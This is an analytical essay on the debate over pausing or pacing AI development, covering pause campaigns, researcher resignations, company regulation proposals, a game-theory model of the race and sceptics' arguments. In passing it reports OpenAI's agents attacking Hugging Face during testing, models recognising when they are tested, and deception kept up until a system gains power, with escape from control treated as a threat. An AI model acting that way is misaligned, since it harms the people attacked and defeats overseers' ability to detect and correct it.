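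Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for about two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He argued that alignment might take decades to solve and that a mistake could kill everyone. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A ban needs enforcement to stop a country that ignores it, and Yudkowsky was unusual in spelling out what enforcement might involve, though his critics took the airstrike proposal as evidence of how extreme his position was.

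Nate Soares did sign the letter. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives an AI system drives that its makers did not choose. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same way, they say, a superintelligence might pursue something only loosely related to what its training rewarded, and would have no reason to leave people alive if they were in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor advanced AI chips and prevent anyone from using them to build superintelligence.

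One objection is that engineers, unlike natural selection, can examine a system and retrain it when it misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while the system is too weak to resist, so people could not recover from a superintelligence's first serious failure. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, made a milder version of this point. He told Struckman and Kupiec that developers usually learn by trial and revision, but with AI there may be a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". The argument is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason for the near-certainty in the book's title, because it does not establish that the first attempt would fail.

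Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and would allow the training of powerful general models only if their safety can be guaranteed. Its first protest was a small one outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries before a summit on AI safety in Seoul. Meindertsma cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as proof that countries can agree on binding limits. But unlike the manufacturers of those chemicals, companies racing towards superintelligence have no obvious substitute to switch to.

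In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more demanding appeal. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. While the 2023 letter was mostly a request to companies for time, the new statement would give the public a say in whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, even if scientists came to think it safe.

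### The resignations of Coxon and Benton

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. For three years he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Coxon accused both of racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but kept building despite the risk because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In his view, a decision this dangerous should not be made on "a private company's Slack", its internal chat.

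He was leaving the industry altogether. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he said many of his colleagues had begun to use words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to superintelligence.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to "cut corners". He had worked there for only four months and did not allege that it had broken a particular rule or hidden an accident. His account is therefore better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of misconduct, and senior safety staff at Anthropic publicly confirmed much of what he said about those beliefs. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its models. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that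 company just as harshly.

*But he fails to answer the most essential question* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's post, which warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the support Coxon received from colleagues still in their jobs and partly to public anger about data centres, which had grown during 2026. He adds that a claim can seem more plausible because people keep seeing it, so the number of views does not make Coxon more credible than those who had warned before him.

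Politicians quickly noticed the warnings. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quotes one House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." The speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while the city considered its own AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

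Forlini's objection that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger is only partly fair. Coxon hoped that American companies would agree to pace themselves, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also urged researchers inside the companies to speak up. But he did not explain who would enforce a ban or what would end it, and he suggested nothing that ordinary readers could do.

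Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned, and published his reasons on 11 September because of the attention to Coxon's post. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton agreed that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety, and thought that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He proposed more specific remedies than Coxon had, saying that companies should disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let outsiders check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

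### How long a stop should last

Companies can accept a pause of fixed length more easily than the other proposals because they know when they can start again. But the pause may end before anyone has solved the problem that justified it. A ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety avoids this, but could become permanent if they never agree. Many supporters would accept that, but others, including many of the scientists who signed the 2023 letter, would consider a permanent ban a serious loss because they want the medical and scientific benefits of more capable AI.

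The proposals also differ in what they would forbid. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so under the 2025 statement a company could keep training more powerful models and claim that none of them was superintelligent. Limits on chips or computation are easier to check, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares favour them. But inspectors would need access to data centres all over the world, and the limits would also apply to some harmless models.

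A slowdown is a more modest demand than a halt. Benton thinks that merely holding progress at its 2026 pace "could be a win", since the companies are trying to go much faster. More than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government that July to support a coordinated slowdown. The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about what extra time would achieve. A slower pace gives researchers a better chance of keeping up if they can learn to control more capable systems step by step, but it only postpones the disaster if the methods that work on weaker systems fail on a superintelligence.

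Governments would currently struggle to enforce even a modest slowdown, because they cannot see what AI companies are training. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He doubts that politicians will be willing to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see its most advanced models, so he went to work on independent checks first.

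## The companies' case for building AI under rules

The heads of the leading AI companies accept much of the case for slowing down. They agree that AI could cause a catastrophe and that competition makes one more likely, yet they keep building it. They argue that others would build it if they stopped, that careful companies can raise standards across the industry, and that the benefits are too large to give up. They also want governments to set rules for everybody. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for licences. By the end of 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted limits on how fast companies make their models more capable.

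### Why people who fear AI build it

Amodei has made this case at the greatest length. He began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, each year of delay means that more people die of diseases AI could have cured.

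The timetable looks optimistic even by Amodei's figures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get approved in America or Europe. He wants regulators to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. Without such reforms, a drug that AI designed in 2030 would not reach most patients until the late 2030s.

Amodei also argues that if careful companies refused to build the technology, they would leave it to "authoritarian powers", chiefly China. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its domestic competitors. In a June 2026 post quoted by *What's Happening Now*, it wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve little else.

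Amodei's most distinctive claim is that a careful company can improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and explains how it works in hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei offers his own recollection as evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice just because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The mechanism is still plausible, because companies compete fiercely for researchers.

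The companies' case depends on whether care reduces the risk enough. Amodei thinks developers can make the risk "very small" by training models carefully, examining how they work and holding them back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with a fixed chance of disaster. If Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right that no existing method would control a superintelligence, a careful company would fail much as a careless one would, and setting a good example would do very little good. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his answer to this objection more than he argues for it.

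### From licences to compulsory tests

Altman told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety standards. The agency would test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results.

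Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The Statement on AI Risk called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though none of them had signed the March letter calling for a pause. The statement proposed no policy, so they could sign it without changing their plans. Their signatures are good evidence that they took the danger seriously in public, but they don't show what the three were willing to give up.

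Over the next few years, Anthropic supported AI laws that were much weaker than a licensing requirement. The laws passed in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not ask for stricter rules. In 2023 and 2024 it expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell exactly how, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real threats. Disclosure would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later.

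Amodei still held this view in January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). He recommended "limited rules" until it became clear whether the evidence justified stricter ones. He worried that extreme measures would provoke a backlash, and that regulation could destroy economic value or make matters worse.

Waiting for evidence is sensible when a mistake is small enough to learn from, but lawmakers need years to act, as Amodei himself stressed five months later. By then he thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He now wanted AI models to be treated like aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers.

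Under Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, a qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the risk from these dangers was unacceptable. The proposal also calls for safeguards to stop officials from favouring particular companies. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government inspects.

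This was close to what Altman had requested three years earlier, but his agency would have given permission in advance, whereas under Anthropic's proposal the government would act on test results. Neither proposal would necessarily prevent a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had each published a plan by mid-July. OpenAI issued a report in June, on the same day that Anthropic called for a way to pause. All three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role.

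### The option to slow down

Compulsory tests can keep a dangerous model off the market, but they don't slow its development. Anthropic went further on 4 June 2026, when Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, published a post calling for a way for companies and governments to slow AI development together (Quartz, 2026). They warned that AI might soon design its successors without human help. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

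Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as quoted in Scientific American, but it did not say that anyone should use the option yet. Some headlines made the request sound more drastic, including The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Companies in several countries would agree in advance on what would start and end a pause, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to the text reproduced by Slashdot.

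On 28 July, employees of several competing companies made a similar request in an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and political tools for a coordinated slowdown. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It also said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

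The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that everybody complied. The letter did not request a pause, or even an immediate slowdown. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The first version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. So the letter was partly a statement of company policy, not a staff revolt. Some signatories wanted to go further than the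 letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would start designing a mechanism before the government got involved.

### The race as a two-company game

Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side makes the choice that is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the table, two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

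| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had slowed.

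Suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty *p* on any company that races. Racing pays 4 − *p* if the other company slows and 2 − *p* if it races, while slowing still pays 3 or 1. Slowing is better in both cases when *p* is greater than 1. Both companies then slow down, each gets 3, and neither pays the penalty. In this game, a company that wants to maximize its profit has a good reason to ask for a penalty that applies to both itself and its rival.

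The regulator also has to catch the companies that race. If it catches them only half the time, a penalty of 1.5 becomes an average penalty of 0.75, and a company still gains by racing. The penalty would have to be greater than 2 to deter it. The companies' proposals emphasize verification for this reason, since even a harsh law would be ineffective against secret training runs.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. There are more than two companies, and one that refuses to slow down can tempt the rest to speed up again. Some of the companies are Chinese, so an American penalty can't reach them. In September Amodei accepted that this limits how much democracies can slow down. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them.

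The game also treats the danger as known. Suppose instead that if either company races, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A company that races alone can then expect 70% of 4, or 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get if both slowed. But if its rival races, it can expect 1.4 by racing and 0.7 by slowing, so it does better to race. With these payoffs, the companies may need only reliable proof that their rivals have slowed, not a penalty for racing. Anthropic's conditional promise makes sense if Anthropic sees the race this way.

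With these numbers, the risk has to be above 25% to have this effect. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% would be too low. But the threshold would be much lower for a company that considered extinction far worse than getting nothing. So two executives can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether proof alone would make them slow down.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly. If each refuses to cooperate after the other has cheated, a company that cheats gains 1 in the current round but loses 1 in every later round. A company that cares about the next round at least half as much as the current one then has no reason to cheat, so companies could cooperate without any government. But this cooperation would break down if recursive self-improvement gave one company a permanent lead, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. The signatories of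 *Pacing the Frontier* feared that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, so they had good reason not to rely on trust.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei had previously asked only for the option to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that companies must slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.

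Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He believed even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk. His point about 2023 is fair for technical research, but the people who called for a pause that year also wanted time to write safety rules and set up regulators. Neither task required more capable models, and more than three years later the companies' own employees wrote that the world still had no way to slow down together.

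His plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work in its offices with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first part immediately. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings. They would examine training as well as finished models, so they might notice a secret training run that a test before release would miss.

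Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that this would work. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, they will soon want jobs at Anthropic, and if Anthropic's backers match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf is right that voluntary evaluators provide the verification in the two-company game but not the penalty. They could still expose a broken promise, which would matter to a company that cares about its reputation.

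Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by how hard they would be to reach (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. The hardest would be a deal to slow all AI development substantially or even pause it. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Compliance would be harder to verify than it was for missiles, because satellites could count silos, while a training run can look from the outside like any other work in a data centre.

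The leaders of competing companies were unusually quick to endorse the essay. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman and Hassabis added their support the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier.

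They had agreed on less than this suggests, and none of them specified a pace. Hassabis wrote that the details "need working through". Altman promised to admit evaluators as Anthropic had, but said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be".

### The request for an antitrust waiver

An agreement on speed could be illegal because competition law (antitrust law in the United States) forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. Such deals usually raise prices or reduce quality. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Governments would not have to take part in the talks. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

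Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*) and alleges that the agreement harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks. An American waiver would not solve the problem in Europe, because the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

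Other critics think a waiver would give the companies too much power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan report. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. In the two-company game, an agreement to slow looks exactly like a cartel, because both companies hold back and both gain. The game's payoffs don't include the effects on customers and smaller competitors, who may lose.

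This objection applies much more strongly to a private deal on speed than to sharing information about accidents. A limit set by law would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying a rule that elected politicians had made and could change.

Amodei moved in that direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most capable models in general. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Those two conditions make regulatory capture less likely, because companies often want a federal law to escape state laws and lawsuits. He added that Anthropic had already taken first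 steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

Amodei continued to reject a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". This is compatible with Anthropic's request in June for the option of a temporary pause, but it shows how reluctant the company would be to use that option. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince it.

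### The objection that this reasoning keeps the race going

Any company can say that others will build AI anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic can point to each other, and both can point to China. Each is right about the others partly because they all reason this way. Competitors in any race could use the same excuse once enough of them had joined, however dangerous the race was.

Mowshowitz applies this to Anthropic. He argues that its race towards superintelligence, meant to set a good example, encourages competitors to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He believes those practices are still far from adequate, so he considers this a bad trade-off. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

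He replies that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought right, and that it would lose its influence if it left the race. The events of September give this some support. No company stopped after the 2023 pause letter, whereas the head of a leading company won public support from his main competitors in a single day. But praising an essay is much easier than slowing down, and whether the companies have acted in line with their statements is a separate question.

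The reply justifies keeping up with competitors better than overtaking them. If a rival is only weeks behind, a company that stops will delay the most capable models by only weeks. But a company that releases something well beyond what anyone else has gives the others a new target and a reason to hurry. Amodei himself says a company can raise standards to some extent without being in the lead. Someone who accepted his argument could therefore still want Anthropic to stay slightly behind.

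The companies' financial interest makes it harder to judge when the argument applies. Quartz noted that Amodei's January essay described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while he called for restraint. This financial interest is a good reason for somebody outside the companies to decide how fast is too fast, as Amodei now says he wants, though it does not make the argument wrong. Until a government takes on that job, the companies can keep calling for a penalty without slowing down.

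## The case that warnings of catastrophe mislead

Many people who distrust the AI companies also doubt the danger those companies describe. They think AI already does serious harm, mostly to people with little power over it, and that talk of extinction misrepresents that harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this case in Undark in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. Calo thought most of the signatories were sincere but expected their warning to mislead the public in three ways. It would advertise AI, because a technology powerful enough to end human existence sounds worth buying. It would draw money and attention away from the errors, bias, surveillance and lost work that AI was already causing. And it would raise the standing of the people closest to AI, who could then propose rules that suited them.

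Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a warning can be true even if it helps sell a product, and a sincere expert may still be the wrong person to write the rules.

### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The title compares such a model to a parrot because it strings likely words together without understanding them. Its authors did not welcome the citation. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

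Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused the letter's signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype". They traced the letter to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and taking of other people's data by companies, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. That complaint was partly unfair, since they also praised the letter's call for watermarks, which would help people recognise synthetic media.

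Gebru and colleagues' more fundamental objection was that phrases such as the letter's "powerful digital minds" make people imagine a sentient being behind the text, and so trust the output too readily and blame the machine for harm that a company caused. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Their point about blame is stronger than their point about trust, because people can rely on a chatbot too much without believing that it has a mind. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented cases, trusted it because he took it for a search engine.

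Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. They agreed with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted to give a say to immigrants subject to automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. They said, as many supporters of a pause would, that the race was not inevitable but "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change.

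### Warnings as advertisements

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, calls criticism that repeats the seller's claims "criti-hype". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to the fear of superintelligent machines. Suppose a company announces that its model will soon do all office work, and a critic warns that every office worker will therefore lose their job. The critic has turned a promise into a threat without checking whether the model can do the work. Readers now hear the company's claim from somebody who seems to have no reason to flatter the company.

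NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel makes a related complaint about academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology but study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet and which has hurt nobody.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several writers argued that AI companies' own warnings promote their technology. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are presenting their work as supremely important and deserving of unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, also saw extinction warnings as a way to sell the technology. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, used "criti-hype" to mean "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This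 usage shifts the complaint from critics who repeat a company's claims, perhaps carelessly, to companies accused of a deliberate tactic, an accusation that would require evidence about their motives.

A warning that helps sales misleads people only if it is false or exaggerated, whatever the motive. A chemical company that calls its explosive extremely powerful is advertising it, but the explosive is still dangerous. So the complaint that warnings about AI are misleading advertising depends on whether AI can do what the warnings imply.

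### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most detailed alternative to the view that AI could cause human extinction. After their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, about AI products that do not work as advertised, they wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that AI will change society over decades and that people can keep control of it with familiar tools.

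They expect slow change because a better model does nothing for the economy by itself. Somebody has to build products with it, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Generative AI has also spread more slowly than its number of users suggests. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but most used it rarely, and it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

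Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power and uses it against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit a system's power by giving it access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building in automatic shut-offs.

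They illustrate this with a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. One objection is that a capable system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", partly because developers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to detect deception. Coxon's remark that models know when someone is testing them suggests that the problem is harder than Narayanan and Kapoor make it sound.

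Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They think an AI takeover resembles the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was or was not on course to hit, and further measurements settled the matter. The chance of nuclear war is different, because more observation will not remove the uncertainty. The possibility that the risk of a takeover is zero is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to relax in the meantime, because nobody could dismiss the asteroid until the measurements were in.

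If critics of these warnings are right, discrimination, job losses, inequality and concentrated power deserve more attention than an AI takeover. The two views also lead to conflicting policies. Restricting powerful models to a few supervised companies might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power. Making models widely available would help people defend themselves, but it could release a system that nobody can control.

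Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. They still opposed broad limits on releasing models, because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They preferred "resilience", which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software, but admitted that governments had done little of this. Their defence therefore depends on ordinary policymaking, which they say the American government does badly.

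### What the critics said AI could not do

Critics of extinction warnings disagree about how well AI works. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that AI tools were clearly useful for historical research and that people were adopting them in a normal, "boring even", way. Four days after Vinsel posted that talk, Watters (2026), a critic of education technology, asked in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* whether AI is now working as advertised and answered, "Um no. It is not." Watters also objects to the word "normal" because it makes AI sound like the next step in inevitable progress.

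AI has exceeded the lower estimates of its abilities. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues treated "human-competitive intelligence" as part of an imagined future. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and has made a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI, so it competes with skilled people at some of their hardest work. None of this shows that the models are sentient, so the warning against treating them as minds still applies.

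Calo wrote in 2023 that there was "no obvious path" from existing models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape every effort to contain it. An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation the same year that ChatGPT "isn't even close" to a dangerous superintelligence. This was a fair description of ChatGPT, but it was little evidence about the models that would follow. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes a path to the AI Calo described much easier to imagine, though it did not defeat every possible safeguard or prove hostile intent. Jones wrote in October 2026 that the companies' fears, including loss of control, had not "come to pass", but the attack was a small example of such a loss.

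Jones also found no evidence of recursive self-improvement. That conclusion is too strong, since AI already does much of the programming at the companies that build it. But writing code is only part of research. Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had "unambiguously" rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. They distinguish open-ended work that requires judgement from tasks whose results a computer can easily check, where AI has improved fast. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is wise, because one generation's failure is weak evidence about the next.

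Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer claims about what AI cannot do, but some of theirs have also aged badly. In 2025 they wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering "appears to be modest". In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) discussed how AI researchers should adapt to the rapid advance of AI in their own field, and Narayanan told them, "We're not AI skeptics."

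Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On persuasion, they discount experiments in which people only report a new belief or give a £20 bonus to charity, since many people give to charity anyway. AI could therefore become far more persuasive than any human in ordinary conversation without proving them wrong.

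The Hugging Face attack is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than any forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, and concluded that people need not "fret as much" about how fast capabilities grow. But the attack happened while OpenAI was still testing. They can reply that tighter limits on what the agents could reach, which they recommend, would have prevented it. Even if they are right, outsiders have a reason to care about what companies do before release, as campaigners for a pause have argued.

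The claim that warnings exaggerate AI's capabilities was therefore much stronger in 2023 than it is now. It still applies to anyone who treats superintelligence as an existing product or infers limitless power from a high test score. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds because it never depended on AI being weak. Narayanan says their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that gradual effects don't make AI a normal technology, because effects that begin gradually may not stay gradual. The disagreement has shifted from whether AI is capable to whether people can keep limiting what it is allowed to do.

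### The form of the distraction argument

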